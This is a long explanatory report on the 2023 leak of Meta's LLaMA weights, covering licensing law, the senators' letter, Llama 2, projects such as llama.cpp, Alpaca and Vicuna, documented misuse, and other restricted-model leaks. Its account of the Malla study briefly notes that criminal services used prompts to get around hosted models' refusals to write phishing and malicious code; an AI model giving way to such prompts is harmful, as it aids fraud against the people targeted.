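A person who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent had not filled in a form or promised Meta anything, so Meta could not sue them for breaking the licence. It could sue them for copyright infringement, but only if copyright covers weights. Reading the licence afterwards would not have made them a party to it, though it might have made it harder for them to claim they thought the copy was authorised.

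Meta had a better claim against an approved researcher who posted the weights, but even that was uncertain. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. The court in *ProCD* thought a contract was different enough to survive. Another appeals court took a narrower view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). It ruled against a lyrics website that did not own the copyright in the lyrics but tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying them. A court following that approach might not let Meta use a contract to prohibit copying that copyright law allows.

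To win a contract claim, Meta would also have had to identify the leaker, which it could not do from the download link alone, and prove that this person had agreed to the terms. Even if a court had ordered a researcher to pay damages, it could not have made thousands of strangers delete their copies.

### The senators' letter

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June, three months after the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They said the full model had "regrettably, but predictably" appeared on BitTorrent within days of the announcement. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little it had done to protect it, and that it seemed not to have seriously assessed the risk beforehand. The accompanying press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), also called Meta's vetting minimal.

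The charge that the leak was predictable is fair. Meta had no exact precedent to learn from, but it could have foreseen that one recipient might share files that were easy to copy and in great demand.

Other parts of the letter are less convincing. The senators wrote that Meta appeared not to have even considered the ethical implications of releasing the model. The warnings in the model card show that it had considered some, although they concerned what the model might write, not who might get hold of it. The senators also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and soon took offline. According to VentureBeat, Meta had approved Stanford's access to the weights, so Alpaca could have existed without the leak.

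The senators asked nine questions, several in parts, and wanted answers by 15 June. The most useful questions concerned the access list. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to prevent a leak. They also asked what assessment Meta had made of the chance that the weights would reach people outside the list, and whom it had consulted.

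The senators also asked whether Meta was tracking the use of LLaMA for fraud and spam on its own platforms, and requested copies of its takedown notices. They asked whether it had considered offering the model through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines, and when it thought researchers needed the full weights. They also asked whether there was any level of capability or size above which Meta would not make a model public. The last two questions were about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users' data.

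Full answers would have settled much of what is still uncertain about the leak, including how long the access list was when the torrent appeared. But the letter was a request, and Meta had no legal duty to answer it. Zuckerberg declined to comment when VentureBeat asked about the letter. He told employees at a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to an open approach to AI research. If Meta sent the senators written answers, they do not seem to have become public.

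### What open-source advocates said

Several people who favoured open models told VentureBeat that they saw the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called it a "nasty gram" with an implied "or else". He worried that politicians could restrict open models without passing a law, by pressuring the companies that host or distribute them.

Others suspected that competitors were involved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified before the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and supported the idea of a new AI regulator. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, compared the situation to Microsoft's campaign against the Linux operating system in the 1990s. Neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft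 was involved in the letter, and the senators could have reached their view from the press coverage alone.

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He argued that the largest commercial models were bigger and more capable, and that LLaMA was better than earlier open models but not dramatically larger. He preferred regulating what people do with the technology to restricting who can have it.

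However, size was a poor guide to how much LLaMA had added. GPT-NeoX, the open model Manning used for comparison, had scored not far above chance on MMLU, while the largest LLaMA model got most of the questions right. People who downloaded the torrent got a much better model than any they could have downloaded the month before.

Manning also argued that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. By June, a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better. This suggests that the leak gave the public access to models of this quality about three months earlier. Strict controls on LLaMA in particular are also harder to justify, because keeping one model's weights secret doesn't stop other developers from training something similar.

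Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive of the AI company Together, dismissed the concern about spam. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, and said spammers had far cheaper ways to write their messages. His argument is good for bulk spam in 2023, when running a language model cost more than copying a template. It is weaker for fraud aimed at particular people, where a convincing message to one victim can be worth the expense. Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which society does not restrict even though some people use them to write malware.

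### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. It published the weights of the base models and of versions trained for conversation, and offered them through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face. Meta no longer decided case by case which researchers could have a copy, but the licence still had conditions, including a requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get separate permission.

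The leak may have pushed Meta into an open release. The timing fits, and the leak worked much like a trial of one. Meta could watch thousands of programmers improve its model and see whether any serious harm followed, without having taken responsibility for the decision. The company had also learned that an access list would not keep a popular model private, so a second list would have brought paperwork and complaints without much protection.

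Some of the other reasons for the change predated the leak. Meta had already tried opening a model to everyone with Galactica, and LeCun expected the most open platform to win. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter the week after the leak that Facebook was trying to use open access to set itself apart from its competitors. Clark was describing the restricted release of the first LLaMA, so he already saw openness as Meta's commercial strategy.

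In its announcement, Meta argued that businesses and researchers would build useful things with the models, and that outside developers would find and fix problems faster. It pointed to React and PyTorch, two programming tools it had given away that had become industry standards. Meta did not mention the leak, but that is weak evidence that the leak played no part in the release, since a company is unlikely to credit a new product to a failure of its own access controls.

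The senators did not change Meta's course either. VentureBeat reported in June, citing The Information, that Meta was already working on a commercial version about a week after the letter. Meta published more about safety this time, including test results, a guide for developers and a list of prohibited uses, and it trained the conversational models to behave more safely. These steps addressed some of the senators' complaints, but Meta had probably begun much of the work before the letter.

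The leak probably made it easier for Meta's leaders to adopt a policy they already found attractive. Without the leak, they might have kept the application form for another version or taken longer to permit commercial use. There is no public evidence that they would have kept Llama 2 closed.

Meta has since become more selective about which model weights it publishes. In April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, through its own AI assistant and a limited API, but did not publish the weights. The older Llama models can still be downloaded under Meta's licences.

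### The effect on the number of copies

The takedowns on Hugging Face were the only measure that clearly removed copies of the weights. They removed some of the easiest sources to download from, and must have stopped some people who would not have bothered with a torrent. But a takedown doesn't affect copies that visitors have already saved, which they can upload again. The popularity of the llama-7b page on the same site suggests that Meta either stopped looking for new uploads or chose to tolerate them.

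The GitHub notice may have reduced new downloads for a few weeks by hiding a convenient script. But it came more than two weeks after Presser's announcement went viral, so the people most eager to have the models had already had plenty of time to get them. The senators' letter removed no copies, and nothing the senators asked for would have.

Llama 2 probably did more than any of these to reduce interest in the leaked files. It was a better model and its license allowed commercial use, so most people no longer had a reason to look for the old torrent. But its release gave far more people the weights of a more capable model, so a developer that wants to keep a dangerous model from the public cannot use the same remedy.

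## What did people do with the leaked weights?

By the end of March 2023, people were running LLaMA on laptops and phones, and two university teams had turned it into chatbots. Only some of this work needed the leak. Critics expected a wave of spam and fraud, but the best-documented misuse of the first LLaMA is minor. Some of the cases people cite involve Llama 2, which Meta released openly.

### Running LLaMA on a laptop

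The first users were disappointed. In the interview he published as shawwn, Presser recalled a consensus on Twitter that the models wrote badly. He blamed Meta's example code, which chose words too randomly and didn't penalize repetition, so the output rambled on about the same thing. After he changed the settings, the output seemed to him close to GPT-3's.

Hardware was a bigger obstacle. Stella Biderman, the director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people had no machine capable of running the largest model. Two days after that article, on 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a MacBook's ordinary processor. He wrote on the first *llama.cpp* (2023) page that he had "hacked" it in an evening and had no idea if it worked correctly. He told The Changelog, a podcast for programmers, that he needed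 to make only minor changes because he already had code for quantisation and for GPT-J, an older open model with a similar design.

Quantisation did most of the work. The largest model has 65.2 billion weights, and a byte is eight bits, so the memory it needs is:

- at 16 bits per weight, 65.2 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 130.4 GB
- at 4 bits per weight, 65.2 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 32.6 GB

Gerganov's estimate was about 40 GB, because 4-bit storage has an overhead. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so llama.cpp split the weights into blocks of 32 and gave each block its own scale. If the largest weight in a block was 0.7, the program used steps of 0.1, so it stored a weight of 0.23 as 2 and read it back as 0.2. Each scale took 32 bits, which added one bit per weight and brought the model to 40.8 GB at five bits per weight. That fits in a laptop with 64 GB of memory, while the 16-bit version needs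 at least two of the largest A100 GPUs.

Rounding every weight this coarsely does some damage, and the developers of *llama.cpp* wrote on an early version of its page that they did not yet know how much. Willison tried *llama.cpp* on the first evening and described the steps in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*. Rounding shrank the 7B model from 13 GB to 3.9 GB, and the smaller version correctly gave Neil Armstrong's age and the date of the moon landing. When he asked the 13B model for pun names for a coffee shop run by beavers, it ended up repeating "Beaver Beaver".

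Other people got the 7B model onto much weaker machines within days. A Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) with 4 GB of memory took ten seconds per token, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. At that speed a 100-word answer takes more than 20 minutes. A Pixel 6 phone needed 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and an older Pixel 5 needed one second the next day. Another programmer released Dalai, an installer that reduced the whole process to two commands. By 5 April, 19,000 GitHub users had starred llama.cpp and contributors had halved the memory it needed, according to Justine (2023), a volunteer on the project.

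### Alpaca

LLaMA only continued text. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the 7B model that followed instructions. A week earlier, Presser had guessed that a private ChatGPT might take up to two years. Alpaca was not as good as ChatGPT, but it showed that training LLaMA to follow instructions was cheap.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They gave these as examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which produced 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the results for three hours using eight A100s, which cost less than $100.

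Five members of Taori's team compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 58 percent, and the test covered only single questions, not conversations. The team also found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For instance, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

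The Alpaca team published the data and the training recipe, and put a demonstration online with a content filter and a watermark in the output. They soon withdrew the demonstration, citing its cost and the filter's inadequacies. They held back Alpaca's weights while they asked Meta for guidance.

That restraint had little effect. That evening, a programmer published code for *Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition)* (2023), which reproduced Stanford's results. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Stanford estimated that LoRA would cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 7B model from 112 GB to about 28 GB. The programmer's code fetched LLaMA from an unofficial copy on Hugging Face, so users did not need Meta's approval or even a torrent.

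### Vicuna and delta weights

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Researchers from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on the website ShareGPT. The team wanted to publish the model, but it contained a slightly altered copy of LLaMA's weights, and Meta's licence restricted who could have them.

They solved this by publishing delta weights, the differences between Vicuna's weights and the corresponding weights in LLaMA. If a weight was 0.31 in LLaMA and 0.35 in Vicuna, the delta file contained 0.04. A user who had LLaMA ran a script that added the two files together to produce Vicuna. The delta file was useless on its own, because 0.04 could equally be the difference between −0.20 and −0.16. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned that the file "cannot be used directly". The developers wrote in the documentation for FastChat,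 their software for running Vicuna, that they had chosen this format to comply with the LLaMA licence.

Stanford later published Alpaca in the same way, and so did the makers of StableVicuna, according to the European Open Source AI Index. The method was a sensible way for researchers to avoid redistributing Meta's property, but it was a weak barrier. The copies of LLaMA from Meta and 4chan were identical, so the script worked with either.

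The format was mostly a nuisance. Combining the files for the 13B model by the standard method took about 60 GB of memory, far more than running the quantised model did. But only one person had to do it, and somebody uploaded the combined weights for version 1.1 to Hugging Face with a copy of LMSYS's model card. On 22 June the Vicuna team itself switched to publishing complete weights, still based on the first LLaMA. It moved to Llama 2 on 1 August.

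### Which of these projects needed the leak?

| Project | Where its makers got LLaMA | What its users needed |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Unclear | Their own copy of LLaMA |
| Alpaca | Meta approved them | Nothing for the demonstration, a copy of LLaMA for the weights |
| Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition) | Unofficial copy on Hugging Face | The same unofficial copy |
| Vicuna | Unclear | A copy of LLaMA, until complete versions appeared |

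Stanford did not need the torrent, and Vicuna's developers probably could have done without it too, since they worked at universities that were eligible to apply for the weights. Even the unofficial Hugging Face copy may have come from an approved recipient who converted the files and shared them, which would be a second breach of the access list after the torrent.

Gerganov's case is less clear. When The Changelog's hosts asked whether he had agreed to Meta's terms, he replied, "I submitted a form, but…" and they laughed. He said he had read the terms and wasn't distributing the model. An approved copy would have been enough for him to write llama.cpp, which contains no weights. But the program was useless to anyone without the weights, and Willison's instructions pointed readers to both Meta's form and the torrent. If only approved researchers had been able to use llama.cpp, far fewer people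 would have tested it, reported problems and sent in improvements.

So the leak affected who could use what people built on LLaMA more than who could build on it. Its most lasting product may be llama.cpp, which people now use with many models that have nothing to do with Meta. In February 2026, when Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face, Willison wrote that it was "hard to overstate" Gerganov's impact on running models locally.

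### What critics expected

The Verge reported that when the leak became public, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told his Twitter followers to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". (Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other private information.) Willison was delighted to have the model on his laptop, but he listed romance scams and automated radicalisation among the harms he feared. Presser thought the benefits would far outweigh the harms, though he could imagine somebody connecting a model to a telephone and having it scam grandmothers out of their savings all day.

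Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that much would happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that people had been able to download slightly weaker models such as GPT-J for years. Experts had long predicted malicious use, but Kapoor and Narayanan could not find a documented case outside a research study. They also argued that the hard part for spammers is finding the few people who will fall for a scam, not writing the messages. Some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply.

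Kapoor and Narayanan thought it unlikely that malicious use was going unreported, because the press had found plenty of other misuse, such as students cheating. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a teacher can question a student about a suspicious essay, but the victim of a phishing email can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. They also understated how much better LLaMA was than the earlier open models, which had done far worse on MMLU. But a spammer doesn't need a model that does well in exams, and their point about the cost of messages holds for LLaMA as well as the earlier models.

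They did name one serious threat, a model that keeps up a personal conversation with its victim. They also proposed that people rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months.

### What misuse came to light

In an early case, a 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega used LLaMA-13B to build a Discord chatbot called BasedGPT, which people prompted to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports, however, that Ortega maintained his download was legitimate. If so, this was misuse of an approved copy rather than a leaked one.

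The most systematic evidence from 2023 comes from *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models. The study searched nine underground marketplaces and forums between April and October 2023 and found 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. The underlying models that could be identified were usually OpenAI's. Sellers used prompts to get around the models' refusals, or used older models through the API. One service, FreedomGPT, appeared to use a modified version of Llama 2, which has no connection to the leak.

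The researchers also found 198 malicious chatbots on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT. These ran on five models, four of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. The fifth was Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. This shows that people did misuse a first-generation LLaMA derivative, though it is unclear whether Pygmalion's makers got the LLaMA weights from Meta or the torrent.

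*Malla* is evidence against Ladish's prediction, at least for 2023, because most sellers chose hosted models over one they could run without supervision. But the study could find only advertised services. A fraudster who ran LLaMA at home had no reason to advertise, and no company had logs of the requests.

In a more serious-sounding case, Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers, some from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Accounts differ on which Llama model they used. Pomfret and Pang called it "Llama 2 13B" but said it was released in February 2023, five months before Llama 2. The version of their story in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security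 AI Applications*, also wrote Llama 2, but cited the first LLaMA paper and described a model trained on one trillion tokens, while Llama 2 was trained on two trillion. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) still called it Llama 2.

The developers' own account supports the view that they used the first LLaMA. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that they had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 military dialogues, and they tested the result against Vicuna-13B, another first-generation model. They do not explain in their abstract how they got the weights. They may have used the torrent or one of the many other copies online by 2024, or one of the team's civilian universities could have applied to Meta for access. The licence prohibited military use however they got the weights.

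ChatBIT reportedly beat Vicuna by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. These scores are weak evidence of whether an intelligence analyst could rely on ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau of Meta told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most training sets, but the comparison is misleading because the team was fine-tuning an existing model, and Alpaca had needed only about half as many examples. Still, Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the developers did not say whether anyone was using it.

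Cheung described other Chinese defence projects that clearly used Llama 2. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used it in simulations of radar jamming, and a team at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using it for simulated combat forces. These cases are evidence about Meta's decision to publish Llama 2, not about the leak. They also suggest that ChatBIT's developers would have found a suitable model without the first LLaMA, since Llama 2 had been freely available for almost a year when their paper came out.

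### How soon would the public have had similar models anyway?

Meta's paper had already described how to build a model like LLaMA, by training a fairly small one for a long time on public data. In early May 2023, nine weeks after the torrent appeared, the company MosaicML released MPT-7B, trained on a trillion tokens, as many as LLaMA-7B. Falcon's 40-billion-parameter model followed later that month. Both were open for commercial use.

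Tests that Meta published with Llama 2 suggest that the leak gave a head start of about four and a half months, longer than the roughly three months implied by Manning's view that Falcon was better than LLaMA. On MMLU, Falcon-40B scored 55.4 percent, above LLaMA-13B's 46.9 but below LLaMA-65B's 63.4. MPT-7B scored 26.8, hardly better than guessing, against 35.1 for LLaMA-7B. No open model matched the leaked 65B on MMLU until Llama 2's largest version scored 68.9 in July. However, MMLU is only one test, and Meta had an interest in the outcome.

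The leak may also have changed the dates in this comparison. The enthusiasm for LLaMA showed other developers how many people wanted such a model, and may have led them to release theirs sooner. If it also made Meta more willing to release Llama 2 openly, the public would have waited longer without the leak. An estimate that the leak brought public access forward by three to six months allows for some of this. That was a long time for hobbyists and software developers in 2023, but a modest gain for anyone planning fraud, because they could already misuse OpenAI's models, and many did.

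### Trust between companies and researchers

Biderman told The Verge she worried that if people did not respect a company's good-faith attempt to share its technology, the relationship between researchers and the public would become more adversarial and it would be harder for anyone to release things. She was not defending secrecy, since EleutherAI publishes its own models openly.

Meta kept approving researchers, contrary to what she had feared, and it opened Llama 2 to almost anyone who requested it on its website and accepted the licence. But Meta had commercial reasons to be open, and a company without them might have restricted access instead. The public rarely learns when a company decides not to share a model with academics, so this harm from the leak is hard to measure.

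Some researchers who followed the licence faced delays or extra work that people who ignored it avoided. Stanford's team waited for Meta's guidance before releasing weights that outsiders were already reproducing, and Vicuna's users had to assemble their model from two files.

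## Have other restricted model releases leaked?

Several other restricted models have leaked. Two models from Stability AI, which makes image generators, leaked shortly before the company planned to publish them. In January 2024 somebody leaked a language model that the French company Mistral had shared with customers. The closest comparison with LLaMA is OPT-175B, which Meta had offered to researchers almost ten months before LLaMA through much the same application process. When LLaMA leaked, people still thought OPT-175B had not. A copy has since appeared on a public web page, where it attracted very little attention.

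The table includes LLaMA for comparison. The durations run from when outsiders first got the weights, as far as the dates are known.

| Model | Who received the weights | Screening | How long the restriction held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Four research institutions | OpenAI chose them | At least two months | OpenAI published the model |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 668 entities in the first 12 weeks | Manual check of each application | Roughly 8 to 14 months | Public copy on Hugging Face, permission unclear |
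| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Researchers, number unknown | Sign-up, criteria unknown | 12 days at most | Leak on 4chan before the public launch |
| LLaMA (2023) | Researchers, number unknown | Case by case, apparently quick | 6 or 7 days | Torrent on 4chan |
| SDXL 0.9 (2023) | Researchers, testers and community creators, number unknown | Academic email address for researchers | About two weeks | Torrents, then open downloads |
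| miqu (leaked 2024) | "A few selected customers" | Mistral chose them | Four months at most | Posts on Hugging Face and 4chan |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Researchers at noncommercial organisations, number unknown | Form with details of the organisation | Less than two years | Public compressed copy, permission unclear |

### Two image models that leaked before launch

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. In August 2022, more than 10,000 people were testing a hosted version and making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company also offered the weights to researchers and promised a public release soon. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, explained at the time that researchers could sign up as a "research entity" and download the files from Hugging Face once they had access. Stability AI's announcement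 gave no criteria for approval.

Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to the paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives the date as 17 August 2022 and reports that the model appeared on 4chan before its launch. Stability AI released it to everyone on 22 August, according to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). These dates are consistent if hosted testing began around 5 August, although the database may have dated the first misuse rather than the leak.

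4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with Stability AI's leaked model. The deepfakes were a more direct harm than any documented from the first LLaMA. But the leak gave them access only days early, because Stability AI then let anyone download the weights.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. An approved researcher is an obvious suspect, but people at several organisations probably had the files without applying for them. The development team included staff from the company Runway and a research group at LMU Munich, and Hugging Face stored the weights.

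Stability AI restricted access again in June 2023, with a larger model, SDXL 0.9. Researchers had to apply on Hugging Face using an academic email address, and Stability AI announced at the outset that an open release would follow in mid-July. Its *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* prohibited nearly the same uses as the LLaMA licence but was stricter about sharing. Meta had let recipients distribute copies for noncommercial research, whereas Stability AI's licence was personal and prohibited recipients from distributing, publishing or hosting the weights without written consent.

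A leaker could not have mistaken that for permission, but the model leaked anyway. According to a dated log kept by Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, testers and community creators had early access, and the model was on torrent sites by 9 July. On that day Stability AI quietly opened the downloads to everyone. Two days later it brought back the application form but accepted every applicant. The leak may have prompted Stability AI to loosen access, but the full release was only about a week away, so the company may have had little interest in enforcing the restriction.

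Civitai also warned that people were passing off malicious files as SDXL. Some older formats for storing weights can hide code that runs when a user loads the file, so a person who downloads a leaked model from a stranger has to trust that nobody has tampered with it.

### A leak by a customer's employee

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. An anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. It did so well on several tests that people began to guess who had made it, and one guess was that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, some suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company had recently published another one as a torrent.

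Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that the model was his company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked copy, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Training finished on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in late September 2023, so the customers had the model for four months at most before it leaked.

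Mensch did not name the employee or the customer, and his account is the only public evidence of how the model leaked. He had a reason to play down the leak, and he described miqu as an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". That description is hard to reconcile with a few selected customers, so the list may have been longer than "a few" suggests. Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Mensch left a comment there suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

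The leaker had posted only a quantised copy, which is awkward to fine-tune. Within days another user converted it back to a format with more bits per weight. This could not restore the detail lost in quantisation, but it made the model easier to modify. Developers therefore can't rely on giving recipients only a quantised copy to prevent fine-tuning.

Mistral's customers were businesses, which had more to lose from a leak than an anonymous applicant with a university email address. A business that leaks a supplier's model risks being sued and losing early access to the next model. But its employees may not care about those risks, and Mistral presumably vetted the companies, not everyone who worked there.

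### OPT-175B, Meta's earlier programme

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) invited applications from the same groups that Meta later listed for LLaMA and gave the same reason for the noncommercial licence.

By 26 July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested OPT-175B, and Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) lists about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories among them. That is about one approval for every seven requests, but Meta didn't necessarily reject the rest. Some were probably still waiting, and several applicants may have belonged to the same entity.

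Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an institutional email address and described their research in detail. Staff checked each application for accuracy and consistency before sending a download link. Meta has not published a comparable account of how it reviewed LLaMA applicants.

In March 2023, Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak. By then, people outside Meta had had access to OPT-175B for ten months. A Hugging Face account called Neko-Institute-of-Science has made a full set of the OPT-175B weights public. The file list on its *OPT-175B-NumPy* page suggests that the upload dates from roughly the first half of 2023, so it may have come shortly before or after the LLaMA leak.

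The uploader did not explain where the weights came from or whether Meta had agreed. Since Meta offered the full model only on request, the weights most likely came from an approved recipient or someone who got the files from one. If so, OPT-175B leaked too, and the uploader did little to hide it. In a short note on Hugging Face's *OPT 175B NumPy* page, the uploader complains about how much work it took to convert the files on their own hardware.

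Few people seem to have cared. The page had six likes in October 2024, while the unofficial llama-7b page on the same site had almost 200,000 downloads in a month. Likes and downloads measure different things, but the gap is very large. Rentry's */lmg/ Model Links and Torrents* (2023), a list that 4chan users maintained until the end of May 2023, has dozens of links to LLaMA and models built on it. OPT-175B is not on the list, even though one link leads to Neko-Institute-of-Science's page of compressed LLaMA weights, so the compilers knew of the account that had posted OPT-175B or was about to.

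### GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. According to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI withheld the three larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It then published them in order of size, a few months apart.

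By August 2019 OpenAI had arranged for four institutions to study the largest version of GPT-2 before its release: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre for research on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. OpenAI also wrote a noncommercial legal agreement for sharing models between organisations and published it for other developers to use. OpenAI did not specify how each partner got access, but the Texas and Middlebury projects involved fine-tuning GPT-2, which suggests that at least some partners had the weights.

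There is no sign that any of the research groups given early access to the full GPT-2 model leaked it. OpenAI published it in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. One reason was a survey by Cornell researchers, in which people rated its text only slightly more credible than text from the version that was already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72).

A leak would have been of little use by then. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models that autumn. OpenAI's restriction had lasted until August partly because other developers cooperated. Hugging Face chose not to publish its own large version, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made the same choice about a similar model called Grover.

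The most recent case is AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind began offering the weights for noncommercial use on 11 November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). On its request form, *AlphaFold 3*, Google DeepMind asks for an organisational email address and a website that confirms the organisation exists. Google aims to respond within two or three business days. Recipients may share the weights only within their organisation, and may use them only if they came directly from Google.

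By September 2026, however, AlphaFold 3's weights were also on a public page belonging to LocalFold, a project that runs such models in a web browser. The developer had compressed them to 265 MB. On the page, the developer tells visitors that by downloading the files they accept Google's terms, but does not say whether Google agreed to the arrangement. On a Hugging Face page for related models, *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, the same account states that AlphaFold 3's weights "are not here and will not be", because Google requires people to request them. Somebody that careful about the terms may well have got permission for LocalFold, in which case AlphaFold 3 has had no known leak.

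### Why did some restrictions last longer?

The length of the access list doesn't explain why LLaMA leaked so much faster than OPT-175B, although a longer list does give more people the chance to leak a model. If Meta approved the 668 OPT-175B entities at a steady rate until 26 July 2022 and approved nobody after that, those entities had held the model for a combined 134,000 days or so by the end of the year. To reach the same total in one week, Meta would have had to give LLaMA to about 19,000 recipients on the first day. An entity could be a whole university, so more people may have had access to OPT-175B than this calculation assumes. A single early leak could be bad luck, but miqu also leaked, from what Mensch described as a short list.

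Stricter screening may have helped. OpenAI chose four established institutions for GPT-2, and Meta seems to have examined OPT-175B applicants with some care. But Meta received only about 54 requests a day for OPT-175B, compared with an average of about 700 for LLaMA, so one full-time reviewer could have spent almost nine minutes on each OPT-175B request. A popular model attracts more potential leakers and leaves less time to check each applicant, so it is hard to separate the effect of screening from that of demand.

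Hardware requirements alone do not seem to explain why OPT-175B lasted longer, since some much smaller models also held out. OPT-175B's weights take up about 350 GB at two bytes each, and Meta's code needed 16 V100 GPUs to run them. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory, SDXL 0.9 needed at least 8 GB, and some people ran the smallest LLaMA on a phone. But the largest GPT-2 had only about 1.5 billion parameters, or 6 GB at four bytes each, and did not leak. AlphaFold 3 is small enough to run in a browser, and its restriction lasted far longer than LLaMA's.

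Copying the weights also doesn't require 16 GPUs. At the 200 MB/s that Presser got from Meta's server, OPT-175B would take about half an hour to download. The person who converted it for Hugging Face didn't have enough memory and used about 600 GB of hard-disk space instead, which is extremely slow but cheap. The need for expensive hardware mainly reduces how many people would bother to download a leaked copy.

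That makes public demand the best single explanation. The four models whose leaks were conspicuous all appealed to hobbyists who wanted to run them at home, and three of them surfaced on 4chan. OPT-175B was less attractive. Meta designed it to approximate GPT-3, with the same number of parameters, according to *GPT-Free*, an article in The Batch. It came out before ChatGPT made millions of people want their own chatbot. Meta also let anyone download smaller OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, and promised one with 66 billion. Hobbyists curious about OPT could start with one of those, whereas Meta restricted every size of LLaMA.

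Substitutes may have protected AlphaFold 3 in the same way. LocalFold's developer has collected seven similar models that anyone can download. In a test on one small protein, Boltz-2 did best of the seven, with an average position error of 0.52 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 0.61 for AlphaFold 3. A result on one easy protein is weak evidence of general accuracy, but many researchers who can't get AlphaFold 3 evidently have alternatives.

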